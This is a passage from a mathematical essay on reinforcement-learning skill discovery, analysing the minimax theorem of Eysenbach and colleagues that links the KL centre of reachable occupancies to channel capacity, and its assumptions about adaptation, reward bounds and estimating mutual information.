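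The maximum is the same over the policies at the vertices as over the whole reachable set, because a mixture is never farther from σ than the farthest of its parts. Requiring σ to be reachable doesn't change the result either, because the best σ is the centre, which is reachable. Ji and colleagues prove the theorem with σ free to be any distribution and describe I* as the KL radius of the reachable set.

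*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives another proof in three steps, and uses the result to measure how rich a statistical model is. The first step replaces the farthest policy with the worst probability distribution over policies. This leaves the maximum divergence unchanged because an average never exceeds its largest term. The second step swaps the minimum and the maximum, which the minimax theorem of game theory allows because the average divergence is linear in the probabilities and convex in σ. The third step finds the best σ for fixed probabilities, which is the average occupancy. The average divergence from it is the mutual information.

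The usual minimax theorem requires finite values, but the KL divergence can be infinite. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) deals with this by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into σ, applying the theorem, and then letting the added amount shrink to zero.

The swap also means that the trained distribution over skills is the best random strategy for an adversary who must choose the target occupancy before seeing where the agent starts. If the adversary draws the target from this distribution, every starting point has an average divergence of at least I*.

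### Placing a fire station

Eysenbach and colleagues explain that MISL finds a good starting point because pushing the skills apart also pulls their average towards the policy farthest from it.

Choosing the starting point is a 1-centre problem, a type of facility location problem, like placing a fire station so that the longest drive to any house is as short as possible. The reachable occupancies correspond to the houses, the starting point to the station, and the KL divergence to driving distance.

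The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard way to compute channel capacity, makes this pull explicit. It repeatedly multiplies each policy's probability by the exponential of the policy's divergence from the current average, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Policies far from the average gain probability and draw the average towards them. The algorithm works for small problems, but *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that in complex ones even bounding the capacity may not be analytically feasible.

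With |S| states, the capacity is at most ln |S|, because no distribution diverges from the uniform distribution by more than that. In an environment with three states, the worst cost from the centre is therefore at most ln 3, or about 1.099 nats.

### The same problem in data compression

Information theorists first proved the theorem for data compression. A good code gives short codewords to common symbols and long ones to rare symbols. If a symbol has probability Q(x), its codeword's ideal length is −log Q(x). When a designer builds a code for the distribution Q but the symbols come from P, the average message is longer than necessary by KL(P ‖ Q) per symbol, apart from rounding, which becomes negligible in long messages. This excess is called redundancy. Universal coding is the problem of keeping it small when the designer knows only that P belongs to some set.

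Suppose someone must report where the agent lands, over many episodes, without knowing which policy it follows. A code built for the centre uses about 1.15 bits for state 1 or state 2 and 3.32 bits for state 3. If the agent follows A, the average report takes 1.37 bits with this code and would take 0.47 bits with a code built for A. The redundancy is 0.9 bits (0.624 nats) for A, the same for B, and only 0.064 bits for C.

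*Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (Yagli, Altuğ and Verdú, 2017) describes universal coding as a zero-sum game in which the code designer chooses Q and nature chooses the source distribution. The designer corresponds to the agent in its first move. The adversary in Theorem 4.1, however, picks a reward instead of a distribution, and most of the proof consists of turning one into the other.

*Hierarchical Universal Coding* credits Gallager with the first proof that minimax redundancy equals capacity, and notes that the best code corresponds to a mixture of the sources, weighted by the capacity-achieving probabilities. The centre is the same mixture, with skills in place of sources. Davisson and Leon-Garcia later published a proof and acknowledged Gallager's earlier, unpublished work, according to Ryabko's *Comments on "A source matching approach to finding minimax codes"* (1981). Eysenbach and colleagues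 cite the version of the theorem in Cover and Thomas's textbook, *Elements of Information Theory*.

According to *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013), a stronger version by Merhav and Feder implies that the minimax code is close to the best one for most sources as well as for the worst. However, "most" is measured by the capacity-achieving probabilities, so for skills the stronger version gives no information about policies that training drops.

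### From the worst reward to the farthest occupancy

To prove Theorem 4.1, we work backwards through the game, beginning with the agent's last move. Write q·r for the return Σₛ q(s) r(s). Given a start ρ and a reward r, define a new distribution that gives more weight to rewarding states:

ρᵣ(s) = ρ(s) exp(r(s)) / Z, where Z = Σₛ ρ(s) exp(r(s)).

Taking logarithms and averaging over any distribution q gives

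KL(q ‖ ρ) − q·r = KL(q ‖ ρᵣ) − ln Z.

The left-hand side is the part of the adaptation cost that the agent controls. The right-hand side is smallest at q = ρᵣ, where the divergence is zero, so ρᵣ is the adapted occupancy in the published proof. Eysenbach and colleagues reach the same formula with the calculus of variations. The cost is then

(best achievable return under r) − ln Z.

The term ln Z is called log-sum-exp. It is a softened maximum and always lies between the average reward under ρ and the largest reward in any state.

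Next comes the adversary's move. The best achievable return is itself a maximum, over reachable occupancies ρ⁺, so the adversary's problem is to maximize ρ⁺·r − ln Z over both r and ρ⁺. Two maximizations can be done in either order. Fix ρ⁺ first, and apply the equation above with q = ρ⁺:

ρ⁺·r − ln Z = KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ) − KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρᵣ).

The adversary can do no better than make the last term zero, which requires ρᵣ = ρ⁺. The rewards that achieve this are

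r(s) = ln( ρ⁺(s) / ρ(s) ) + b,

where b is any constant, which cancels out of the regret. The worst reward for a given ρ⁺ thus favours each state according to how much more often ρ⁺ visits it than the start does, and it costs the agent exactly KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ).

The remaining step is to choose the ρ that minimises the distance to the farthest reachable ρ⁺. By the redundancy-capacity theorem, this ρ is the centre, and the distance is I*.

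In the running example, the worst reward aimed at C from the centre is (−0.118, −0.118, 0.693). Adding 0.118 to every entry gives (0, 0, ln 2.25), where ln 2.25 ≈ 0.811. Multiplying each entry of the centre by the exponential of its shifted reward gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.225), and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is C. Under the shifted reward, C's return is 0.162 and ln Z is 0.118, so the cost is 0.044, as expected.

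For A, the formula gives a reward of minus infinity in state 2, which A never visits. The adversary may use only finite rewards, but it can bring the cost arbitrarily close to 0.624 by making the penalty on state 2 large enough. Strictly speaking, then, the "max" over rewards in Theorem 4.1 is a supremum, a limit that the adversary may approach without reaching, but this doesn't change the value of the game.

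### Repairing a step in the published proof

Theorem 4.1 requires the adapted occupancy to be reachable, but its published proof minimizes over all distributions. The resulting ρᵣ is often unreachable.

For example, with the reward (0, 0, 3) from the start of this section, multiplying the centre's 0.1 in state 3 by e³ gives about 2.01. After rescaling, ρᵣ puts 69% of the agent's time in state 3, but no policy can spend more than 20% there. The regret is then 0.6 − 2.07 = −1.47, which would mean the agent had beaten the best achievable return. Adding the divergence of 1.00 gives an adaptation cost of −0.47. A real adaptation cost can't be negative, because neither regret nor divergence can be.

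The table compares the formula with the true cost for several rewards of the form (0, 0, w), starting from the centre.

| Reward w in state 3 | Share of state 3 under the formula | Cost under the formula | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| 0.811 | 0.200 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.691 | −0.468 | 0.044 |

The formula is correct up to w = 0.811, where the adapted occupancy reaches C. Beyond that point, the occupancy cannot move any further, so the true cost stays at 0.044 while the cost given by the formula falls.

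The 2021 paper does not discuss this problem, but we can repair the proof by building the constraint into the penalty. Define

F(q) = KL(q ‖ ρ) if q is reachable, and F(q) = ∞ otherwise.

An agent that minimizes regret plus F(q) will never choose an unreachable occupancy. The convex conjugate of F is the function of rewards

F*(r) = max over q of [ q·r − F(q) ].

Without the reachability constraint, this conjugate would be log-sum-exp. With the constraint it usually has no simple formula, but the proof doesn't need one. The true adaptation cost is the best achievable return minus F*(r). As before, the adversary maximizes over r and ρ⁺ in either order. For a fixed ρ⁺, the adversary's best result is

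sup over r of [ ρ⁺·r − F*(r) ].

This expression is the conjugate of the conjugate, written F**(ρ⁺). By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a closed convex function that is finite somewhere and never minus infinity equals its double conjugate. Such a function is the upper envelope of the affine functions that lie below it, and each reward r is the slope of one of them.

F meets the conditions because the reachable set is closed and convex, the KL divergence is closed and convex in its first argument, and F(ρ) = 0. So F**(ρ⁺) = F(ρ⁺), which is KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ) because ρ⁺ is reachable. The published proof arrives at the same expression, and its last step still holds without changes.

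A more elementary argument confirms this. Restricting the agent to reachable occupancies can only raise its cost, so the log-sum-exp formula is a lower bound on the true cost. The agent can always move to an optimal ρ⁺, with zero regret and a divergence of KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ), so its cost is at most the largest divergence of any reachable occupancy from ρ. The supremum of the lower bound over all rewards equals that largest divergence, so the true worst cost does too.

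The theorem therefore holds as stated if "max" is read as a supremum. But because of the error, anyone who uses the log-sum-exp formula to compute the cost of a particular reward can get a result that is far too low.

### How the theorem fits with the missing policies

The average of the skills can still be the best starting point when the skills omit an optimal policy, because training drops only policies that the agent can reach easily enough from that average. In the running example, the distance from the average is 0.044 for C and 0.624 for A. C is both missing from the skills and easy to reach because its occupancy is close to their average.

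Under the reward (0, 0, 3), an agent that picks its best skill has a regret of 0.3. An agent that starts from the centre and adapts ends with no regret and incurs a penalty of 0.044 for the move.

No policy that training drops has a larger divergence from the centre than the skills do, but some come close. Training also drops C′, the variant of C that spends half its time in state 3, and its divergence from the centre is 0.511, compared with 0.624 for a skill. Knowing that training dropped a policy is therefore not enough to conclude that adapting to it will be easy, and we also need its divergence from the centre.

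The hardest rewards for the adapting agent are those for which one of its skills is optimal. Although the agent has already learned that skill, in the game it starts from the average of the skills and incurs a penalty for every departure from that average, including a return to the skill. The theorem therefore doesn't measure the value of keeping the skills as separate policies that the agent can choose from once it knows the reward.

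### Why not start with the most even coverage?

A natural alternative is to choose the reachable occupancy with the highest entropy, which spreads the agent's time over the states as evenly as the environment allows. Some pretraining methods maximize entropy directly. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, APT, as an entropy-maximization method for learning from images.

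A small example shows how the two starting points can differ. From a start state, one action always leads to state 1, and the other leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The agent then stays where it landed. If we leave out the start state as before, the two policies have occupancies (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the reachable set is the line segment between them.

To find the centre, write it as (x, 1 − x) and make the two policies equally far from it:

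−ln x = −ln 2 − ½ ln( x(1 − x) ).

This simplifies to (1 − x)/x = 1/4, so x = 0.8. The centre is (0.8, 0.2), and each policy is ln 1.25 = 0.223 nats away. Training reaches this centre by choosing the first policy with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Yagli and colleagues work through the same case as a communication channel, the Z-channel, which also has a capacity of ln 1.25 nats. In this channel, one input always arrives correctly and the other arrives wrong half the time.

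| Starting occupancy | Divergence to (1, 0) | Divergence to (0.5, 0.5) | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| (0.5, 0.5), highest entropy | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.75, 0.25), equal mixture | 0.288 | 0.144 | 0.288 |
| (0.8, 0.2), centre | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The highest-entropy start's worst-case cost is more than three times the centre's. An adversary exploits this start by offering a large reward for state 1. With a reward of 3 there, the cost is 0.645 from the highest-entropy start and 0.211 from the centre. The highest-entropy start does better if the reward favours state 2. With a reward of ln 4 there, it is already optimal and its cost is zero, while the centre's cost is 0.223.

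The equal mixture is the midpoint of the segment, which would be the 1-centre under ordinary straight-line distance. Its worst cost is higher than the centre's, so the learned probabilities matter as well as the choice of skills. Many skill-learning methods fix equal probabilities for all labels, but Ji and colleagues prove that this need not make the result worse, because the network can assign several labels to the same skill. With five equally likely labels, it could use three for the first policy and two for the second.

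The centre also depends on the choice of KL divergence as the measure. Yagli and colleagues discuss a stricter measure for compression, which uses the largest log-ratio between two distributions for any outcome instead of the average. Under that measure, the best start weights each state in proportion to the highest probability any policy gives it. In the two-policy example, those probabilities are 1 and 0.5, so the best start becomes (0.667, 0.333).

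Starting from the highest-entropy occupancy instead of the centre hurts the agent much more in some environments than in others. If every distribution over states is reachable, the centre is the uniform distribution, which also has the highest entropy, so the agent loses nothing. In the running example, the policy with the highest-entropy occupancy is C, which training drops. Its worst cost is 0.661, only slightly above the centre's 0.624.

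The loss can also grow without limit as the number of states increases. Ryabko (1979), in *Coding of a Source with Unknown but Ordered Probabilities*, studied compression when the designer knows only that the symbols are listed in decreasing order of probability. With two symbols, the possible sources are exactly the occupancies between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), as in the two-policy example. With n symbols, the corresponding environment has n actions, and the kth action leads to each of the first k states with equal probability. Setting all the divergences equal gives a centre whose kth share is proportional to (k − 1)^(k − 1) / k^k, with the first term equal to 1. The largest divergence from the centre is the logarithm of the sum of these terms.

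For three states, the centre is about (0.715, 0.179, 0.106) and its worst-case loss is 0.335, compared with ln 3 = 1.099 for the uniform start, which has the highest entropy. For ten states, the loss is 0.610 from the centre and 2.303 from the uniform start. As the number of states n grows, the loss grows like ln n from the uniform start but only like ln ln n from the centre. The uniform start does badly because it gives the last states as much weight as state 1, even though the agent can never favour them over state 1.

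Schneider and colleagues interpret the 2021 result as a reason to pretrain one initial policy, with no skill label, and then fine-tune it. Their own method rewards the agent for visiting states with high empowerment rather than aiming for the centre. They define empowerment as the largest mutual information between the agent's actions and the states that follow. In the two-policy example, actions have no effect once the agent has landed, so states 1 and 2 both have zero empowerment. Both policies and all their mixtures then receive the same reward in pretraining, so pretraining doesn't favour (0.8, 0.2) over any other starting point.

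## What the theorem assumes about adaptation, regret and rewards

Theorem 4.1 idealises pretraining and fine-tuning. It assumes that the agent starts from a centre that training found without error, reaches its new occupancy in one exact step, and faces rewards of any size. Some of these assumptions can change without affecting the result, but changing others moves the best starting point or removes the guarantee.

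### Adapting in one exact step

Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the agent's last move is one step of natural gradient ascent. An ordinary gradient step moves in the direction that raises the return fastest for a given change in the parameters. A natural gradient step is instead the steepest for a given change in the distribution that the parameters produce, so its direction does not depend on how the designer parameterizes that distribution.

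The starting occupancy can be written with one parameter per state, so that ρ(s) is proportional to exp(θ(s)). The gradient of the return with respect to θ(s) is then ρ(s)(r(s) − ρ·r). The natural gradient corrects this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the distribution responds to each parameter, and leaves r(s) up to a constant that has no effect. A step of size 1 therefore adds r(s) to θ(s), which multiplies ρ(s) by exp(r(s)) and gives the adapted occupancy ρᵣ from the proof. If no policy can produce ρᵣ, a projection after the gradient step moves the agent to the reachable occupancy q with the smallest KL(q ‖ ρᵣ). This kind of update is called mirror descent.

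No practical algorithm takes such a step. The 2021 paper calls this adaptation procedure "a very strong (hypothetical) reinforcement learning algorithm" because it searches directly among occupancies. A real agent controls only its policy's parameters and has to explore to learn how they affect the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how the agent collects data, estimates occupancies and updates its parameters.

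The two-policy example, in which only the second action can lead to state 2, shows how much the choice of gradient matters. Suppose the reward is ln 4 in state 2 and only the landing state counts. The agent starts at the centre, (0.8, 0.2), and every method takes one step of size 1.

| Method | Probability of the second action | Share of state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary gradient on the action's log-odds | 0.44 | 0.22 |
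| Natural gradient on the policy | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Natural gradient on the occupancy | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A larger step would take the slower methods further, but the ordinary gradient also depends on the choice of parameter. If the parameter were the action's probability instead of its log-odds, the same step size would move that probability from 0.4 to above 1.

### What a learner pays for

Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, compare several natural gradients for reinforcement learning. Their analysis uses an identity that splits the divergence between two policies' state-action occupancies into two parts:

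KL between state-action occupancies = KL(ρ₁ ‖ ρ₂) + Σₛ ρ₁(s) × KL( π₁(· | s) ‖ π₂(· | s) ).

The adaptation cost in Theorem 4.1 includes only KL(ρ₁ ‖ ρ₂), the change in how often the agent visits each state. The standard natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade proposed, instead uses the change in how the agent acts in each state. A method by Morimura and colleagues uses the sum of the two changes.

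The two parts can differ a lot. In the two rooms, the policy that matches the equal mixture stays in X with probability 0.909 and has an occupancy of (0.55, 0.45). If the reward favours X, the agent has to raise that probability to 1. The change in occupancy is −ln 0.55 = 0.598 nats, while the change in actions is −ln 0.909 = 0.095 nats. An update that is small by the standard natural policy gradient's measure can therefore be large by the theorem's.

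The theorem has some support beyond its own idealized step. With step size t, the KL term has weight 1/t. The agent could move from its starting occupancy ρ to an optimal occupancy ρ⁺, with no regret and a penalty of KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ)/t. It chooses the move with the lowest sum of regret and penalty, so its regret is at most KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ)/t. If it starts at the centre, this bound is at most I*/t for every reward.

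Müller and Montúfar prove a bound of the same form for gradual learning. For natural gradient flow, the limit of many very small steps, they show that the regret after time t is at most D/t, where D is the divergence from the start to an optimal policy, in the measure that the method uses. For Morimura's method, D is the KL divergence between state-action occupancies. If the designer trains skills on state-action pairs, starting from their average therefore gives regret of at most I*/t for every reward, where I* is now the largest mutual information between the skill and the state-action pair. No other start has a lower worst-case value of this bound.

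The result still requires exact gradients, a separate parameter for each action in each state, and an environment where every policy visits every state. The bound is also loose late in learning, when the regret shrinks exponentially.

For Kakade's method, the same reasoning leads to a different start. In the two-policy example, D depends on how unlikely the best action is at the start, so the worst case is lowest when both actions have probability 1/2. That gives the occupancy (0.75, 0.25) instead of the centre.

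Yang and colleagues object that starting from the average is impractical, since most skill-learning methods begin fine-tuning from one of the learned skills. The average is easy to run but harder to improve. If the agent adjusts only the probabilities of its skills, it can never do better than its best skill, so in the running example it could not learn C. To learn C, the agent needs a single policy that reproduces the average, and it can build that policy from the mixing formula only if it can estimate each skill's occupancy in every state.

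### The worst reward leaves no regret

Under the worst reward, the regret is zero, although the adaptation cost is often described as regret. Let ρ⁺ be the reachable occupancy with the largest KL divergence from the starting occupancy ρ, and suppose ρ⁺ visits every state that ρ visits. The worst reward, r(s) = ln(ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)), makes the adapted occupancy equal to ρ⁺. This occupancy is also optimal under r. If another reachable occupancy had a higher expected reward, the adaptation cost would exceed KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ), which is the maximum for any reward. The agent therefore ends with an optimal policy, and the adaptation cost consists entirely of the KL divergence.

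Policy A never visits state 2, so the adversary can only approach this limit. With the centre, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), as the starting point, the adversary aims at A with a reward of ln 2 in state 1, zero in state 3, and a penalty in state 2 that it can make arbitrarily large. The agent's best response to a penalty of L is a mixture of A and B in which the weight x on B satisfies x/(1 − x) = e^(−L)/2.

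| Penalty L in state 2 | Share of state 2 after adapting | Regret | KL divergence | Adaptation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.208 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.565 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.604 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.624 | 0.624 |

As the penalty grows, the cost rises and the regret disappears. The rewards that determine the best starting point are therefore not the ones that leave the agent with the most regret. Theorem 4.1 does not identify the starting point that minimizes the largest regret after adaptation.

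The theorem does limit regret indirectly. Regret never exceeds the whole adaptation cost, so an agent that starts at the centre and adapts in this way has regret of at most I* (0.624 in the running example), however large the reward is.

Whether the KL term is worth minimizing depends on what it represents. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that it could represent the effort of learning, or that it could protect against overfitting when the agent has seen only a few noisy samples of the reward. In the second case, moving far from the starting point is risky because the agent may be responding to noise.

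### Rewards without a size limit

The KL term has a weight of 1 in the theorem, which looks arbitrary but makes no difference while rewards can be any size. Suppose the weight is λ. Dividing the reward by λ divides the regret by λ too, so

regret under r + λ × KL = λ × (regret under r/λ + KL).

As r ranges over all possible rewards, so does r/λ. The value of the game becomes λI*, and the best starting point is still the centre.

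This argument fails if every state's reward must lie between 0 and B. For small B, the agent gains little from moving. If it stays at ρ, its cost is the regret (ρ⁺ − ρ)·r. Moving can lower that cost by at most ln Z − ρ·r, where Z is the sum of ρ(s) exp(r(s)) as before.

To bound the saving, replace r by t × r and let t rise from 0 to 1. The slope of ln Z at t = 0 is ρ·r. Its second derivative is the variance of the reward under the adapted distribution, which is at most B²/4 because the rewards lie within a range of B. Integrating twice gives

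ln Z − ρ·r ≤ B²/8.

The adversary's main aim is thus to maximize (ρ⁺ − ρ)·r. For a given ρ⁺, it does this by paying B in the states that ρ⁺ visits more often than ρ does, and nothing elsewhere. The resulting regret is B times the total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The worst adaptation cost from ρ is therefore

B × (largest total-variation distance from ρ to any reachable occupancy),

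minus a correction of at most B²/8. To first order in B, the best start is the one whose farthest occupancy is nearest in total variation, and the KL divergence drops out.

In the two-policy example, a start (x, 1 − x) has total-variation distance 1 − x to the occupancy (1, 0) and x − 0.5 to (0.5, 0.5). These distances are equal at x = 0.75, so the best start moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.75, 0.25). In the running example, the best start is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) under both measures.

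For larger B, we can find the best start in the two-policy example by making the worst costs of the two kinds of reward equal.

| Largest reward B | Best start | Its worst cost | Worst cost from (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.750, 0.250) | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| 1 | (0.765, 0.235) | 0.161 | 0.205 |
| 3 | (0.796, 0.204) | 0.216 | 0.223 |
| No limit | (0.800, 0.200) | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The centre is nearly the best start once rewards can reach 3. At B = 1, its worst cost is 27% higher than necessary.

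These values of B assume a weight of 1 on the KL term. With a weight of λ, the relevant limit is B/λ. A learner that takes small steps has a large λ, so total variation describes its first step better than KL divergence does, even if the rewards are not small.

For intermediate B, the penalty for a reward aimed at ρ⁺ is the minimum over reachable q of KL(q ‖ ρ) + B × (total-variation distance from q to ρ⁺). The agent moves part of the way from ρ to ρ⁺ and incurs regret for the remaining distance. *(f,Γ)-Divergences* (2020) develops the general theory of such combinations, which lie between divergences like KL and distances like total variation.

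### Rewards on actions, and a fixed start

The theorem assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Adding the previous action to the state extends the proof to rewards that depend on actions, but it also changes the reachable set and therefore its centre.

Suppose the agent in the running example has no further actions after its one choice. If the description of the landing state includes that choice, an observer can always identify the policy. Training then gives A, B and C probability 1/3 each, and I* rises from 0.624 to ln 3 = 1.099. The new start, averaged over actions, is (0.433, 0.433, 0.133).

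This start prepares the agent for rewards that the original theorem excludes, such as one point for taking the third action. If the reward depends only on the state, the worst cost from this start is 0.629, slightly above the centre's 0.624. The increase is larger in the two-policy example, where the same change gives equal probabilities and the start (0.75, 0.25), and the worst cost under state rewards rises from 0.223 to 0.288.

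The distribution over starting states must also be the same in training and in use. As Ji and colleagues note, mutual-information methods generally assume a fixed starting state, and the skills they learn are specific to it. Suppose an agent trains in the two rooms, always starting in X. One skill stays in X, and the other moves to Y and stays there. If the agent later starts in Y, the first skill's behaviour is arbitrary, because it never visited Y in training. If it also stays in Y, neither skill ever visits X, so the optimal occupancy for any reward that favours X is at infinite divergence from the skills' average occupancy. The theorem holds for any known starting distribution, but the skills must be retrained if that distribution changes.

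### Training that finds the exact optimum

The theorem assumes that training can give any probability to any policy, but practical methods train one network and often fix equal probabilities for all labels. Ji and colleagues prove that fixing equal probabilities loses no mutual information if the label is continuous, but it can lose some if the number of labels is finite. In the two-policy example, two equally likely labels give at most 0.216 nats, compared with 0.223 for the best probabilities.

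That 3% loss in the objective raises the worst adaptation cost by 29%. The identity used to analyse the skills implies that if the mutual information falls short of I* by δ, the KL divergence from the resulting average to the centre is at most δ. But this bound does not ensure a small divergence from every policy to the new average.

A rare state makes the problem much worse. Suppose one action always leads to state 1, and the other leads to state 2 with probability 0.01 and to state 1 otherwise. The maximum mutual information is only 0.0037 nats, so training can ignore the second action and lose almost nothing on its objective. The agent then starts with no probability on state 2, and its worst adaptation cost is infinite. If rewards are between 0 and B, however, the cost is at most 0.01 × B. The problem is therefore most serious when a rare state could have a very large reward.

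Real training also replaces the mutual information with a lower bound. A second network, the discriminator, tries to identify the skill from a visited state. If it assigns probability q(z | s) to skill z, then

I(S; Z) ≥ H(Z) + average of ln q(z | s),

where H(Z) is the entropy of the skill label. The gap is the average KL divergence from the true probabilities of the skills, given the state, to the discriminator's. A weak discriminator can therefore make two distinct skills look alike, and training may then abandon a skill that the exact objective would keep.

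Some methods also change the objective. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), which introduced a widely used skill-learning method, rewards each skill with a bonus for acting as randomly as possible. The proof that every skill lies at a vertex does not cover this bonus, because the bonus can outweigh the gain from a slightly more distinctive occupancy.

### How much mutual information a sample can confirm

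McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on how much mutual information can be confirmed from samples. Suppose a method uses N samples, with N at least 50, to compute a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with probability 0.99 for every possible distribution. Then with probability at least 0.96, the bound is no larger than 2 ln N + 5 nats. Confirming 100 nats would therefore take about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

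The difficulty comes from rare events, which can dominate the KL divergence even when the samples miss them. N samples have at least a one-in-four chance of missing any event with probability 1/N or less. McAllester and Stratos illustrate this with the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which bounds the KL divergence from below by the average of a function f under one distribution minus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the other. The adversary in the proof of Theorem 4.1 maximizes the same expression, with f as the reward function. Training a neural network to estimate KL divergence this way is therefore a search for the worst-case reward function, and it can miss a large reward in a state that was never sampled.

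*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes from a related theorem that a reliable lower bound needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information. This is not a serious obstacle for skill learning with few labels. With 1,000 labels, the mutual information is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, which corresponds to about e^6.9 ≈ 1,000 samples.

A skill learner can also avoid this limit, which applies to methods that must work for every distribution. It chooses the distribution of its labels, so it knows H(Z) exactly and only has to estimate the discriminator's average log-probability. Ordinary sampling estimates this well if the designer prevents the discriminator from assigning probabilities too close to zero. McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating mutual information as a difference of two entropies, since the limit does not apply to upper bounds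 on entropy. However, an accurate estimate doesn't show that training has maximized the mutual information.

### Preparing for the worst reward or the average one

Eysenbach and colleagues contrast their worst-case criterion with meta-learning, which trains an agent on a range of tasks so that it can learn similar ones quickly. Meta-learning usually aims for good average performance and needs a distribution of training tasks. The worst-case criterion doesn't need that distribution, so it suits a designer who can't credibly say which rewards are likely. It also suits one who must guarantee a limit on the loss to every user, including the one with the most awkward task.

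If the designer knows which rewards are plausible, preparing for the worst case can be wasteful. Suppose rewards are large enough that the agent always moves all the way to an optimal occupancy, so the only penalty is the KL divergence. If w(z) is the probability that occupancy z will be the optimal one, then by the identity, the starting occupancy with the lowest average penalty is the average of the optimal occupancies, weighted by w.

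In the two-policy example, a designer might believe that (1, 0) will be optimal nine times in ten. The best start is then (0.95, 0.05), with an average cost of 0.129, compared with 0.223 from the centre. If that belief is wrong and (0.5, 0.5) is always optimal, the cost from this start is 0.830, while the cost from the centre is still 0.223.

The centre is also the best average-case start if we believe that the optimal occupancies occur with the probabilities that training gives to the skills. In the running example, these probabilities are close to those from a natural belief, that reward directions are random. A and B are then each optimal for about 47% of directions and C for about 6%, which gives a start of (0.447, 0.447, 0.106), very near the centre. In other environments, the start for random rewards can be much further from the centre.

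### What remains when a premise changes

The theorem depends more on some premises than on others. The table separates changes to the premises that leave an exact result from those that leave a weaker guarantee or only an intuition.

| Change | What remains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive weight λ on the KL term | Same centre, with value λI* | Exact |
| Rewards on actions, or another known starting distribution | The same theorem with a new centre, after new training | Exact |
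| Rewards limited to [0, B] | A worst cost of at most I* from the centre, though another start may do better | Weaker |
| Gradual, exact natural gradient on state-action occupancies | Regret of at most I*/t, if the skills were trained on state-action pairs | Weaker |
| Training that falls short of I* by δ | An average within δ nats of the centre, with no limit on the worst cost | Weaker |
| Average cost over a known range of large rewards | A best start given by the weighted average of the optimal occupancies, usually not the centre | Exact, but for a different start |
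| Ordinary policy gradients in a neural network | The idea that a start close to many optimal occupancies should be easier to adapt | Intuition |

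## What is guaranteed if the agent only picks its best skill

The simplest realistic way to use trained skills involves no further learning. Once the designer reveals the reward, the agent estimates each skill's return, for example by trying each one a few times, and then keeps using the best. In the running example, the agent has skills A and B and earns the larger of their two returns.

An agent that only picks its best skill has no worst-case guarantee like the one for an agent that adapts from the centre. Under the reward (0, 0, w), its regret from lacking policy C is 0.1w, which increases without limit as w grows. The adapting agent's regret never exceeds 0.624.

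Limiting the size of the rewards doesn't help much. *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) scores a set of policies by the return of its best member under the worst reward whose squared entries sum to at most 1. It proves that no set can score above −1/√|S| when rewards are on states, because the adversary can give every state the reward −1/√|S|, and then every policy has that return. In the running example this upper bound is −0.577. A and B together score −0.644, while C alone scores −0.6, and adding A and B to C leaves the score at −0.6. The worst reward makes every state bad, so the score favors spreading time evenly across states and gives no credit for having several policies to choose from.

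The criterion can still help a designer decide which policies to train. Zahavy and colleagues build a set by repeatedly adding the best policy for the reward on which the current set performs worst. Starting from A and B, this procedure would add C. In a grid world, it needed four policies to reach an average return of 0.1 over 500 random rewards, while two simpler procedures needed seven and nine.

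### A guarantee for random rewards

Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average reward instead of the worst one. They state it in terms of empowerment, defined over skills instead of single actions. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between skill and state that a given set of skills achieves from a given starting state. Potential empowerment is the most that any set could achieve from that state, or I* for that state. The guarantee uses effective empowerment, so it also covers imperfectly trained skills.

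The reward in each state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/b(s). Here b is a reference distribution that gives every state positive probability. If b is uniform over three states, each reward has variance 3. Let J be the average, over these random rewards, of the best skill's return. Any policy chosen before the reward is known earns zero on average, so J measures the value of choosing a skill afterwards. The theorem is

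J ≥ I(S; Z) / (c√(2π)), where c is the largest value of ln(1 + x)/√x, about 0.805.

The best skill's average return is therefore at least about half the mutual information. The variance of the rewards sets the units, so halving every reward would halve both J and the bound.

Setting the reward variance to 1/b(s) stops the result from depending on how finely the designer divides up the states. Suppose each state is split into two identical halves, and each policy divides its time equally between them. If the reward variance were 1 everywhere, the split would halve the variance of every policy's return, because the two halves' rewards partly cancel. With variance 1/b(s), the split also halves b, which doubles the reward variance in each half and exactly offsets this reduction.

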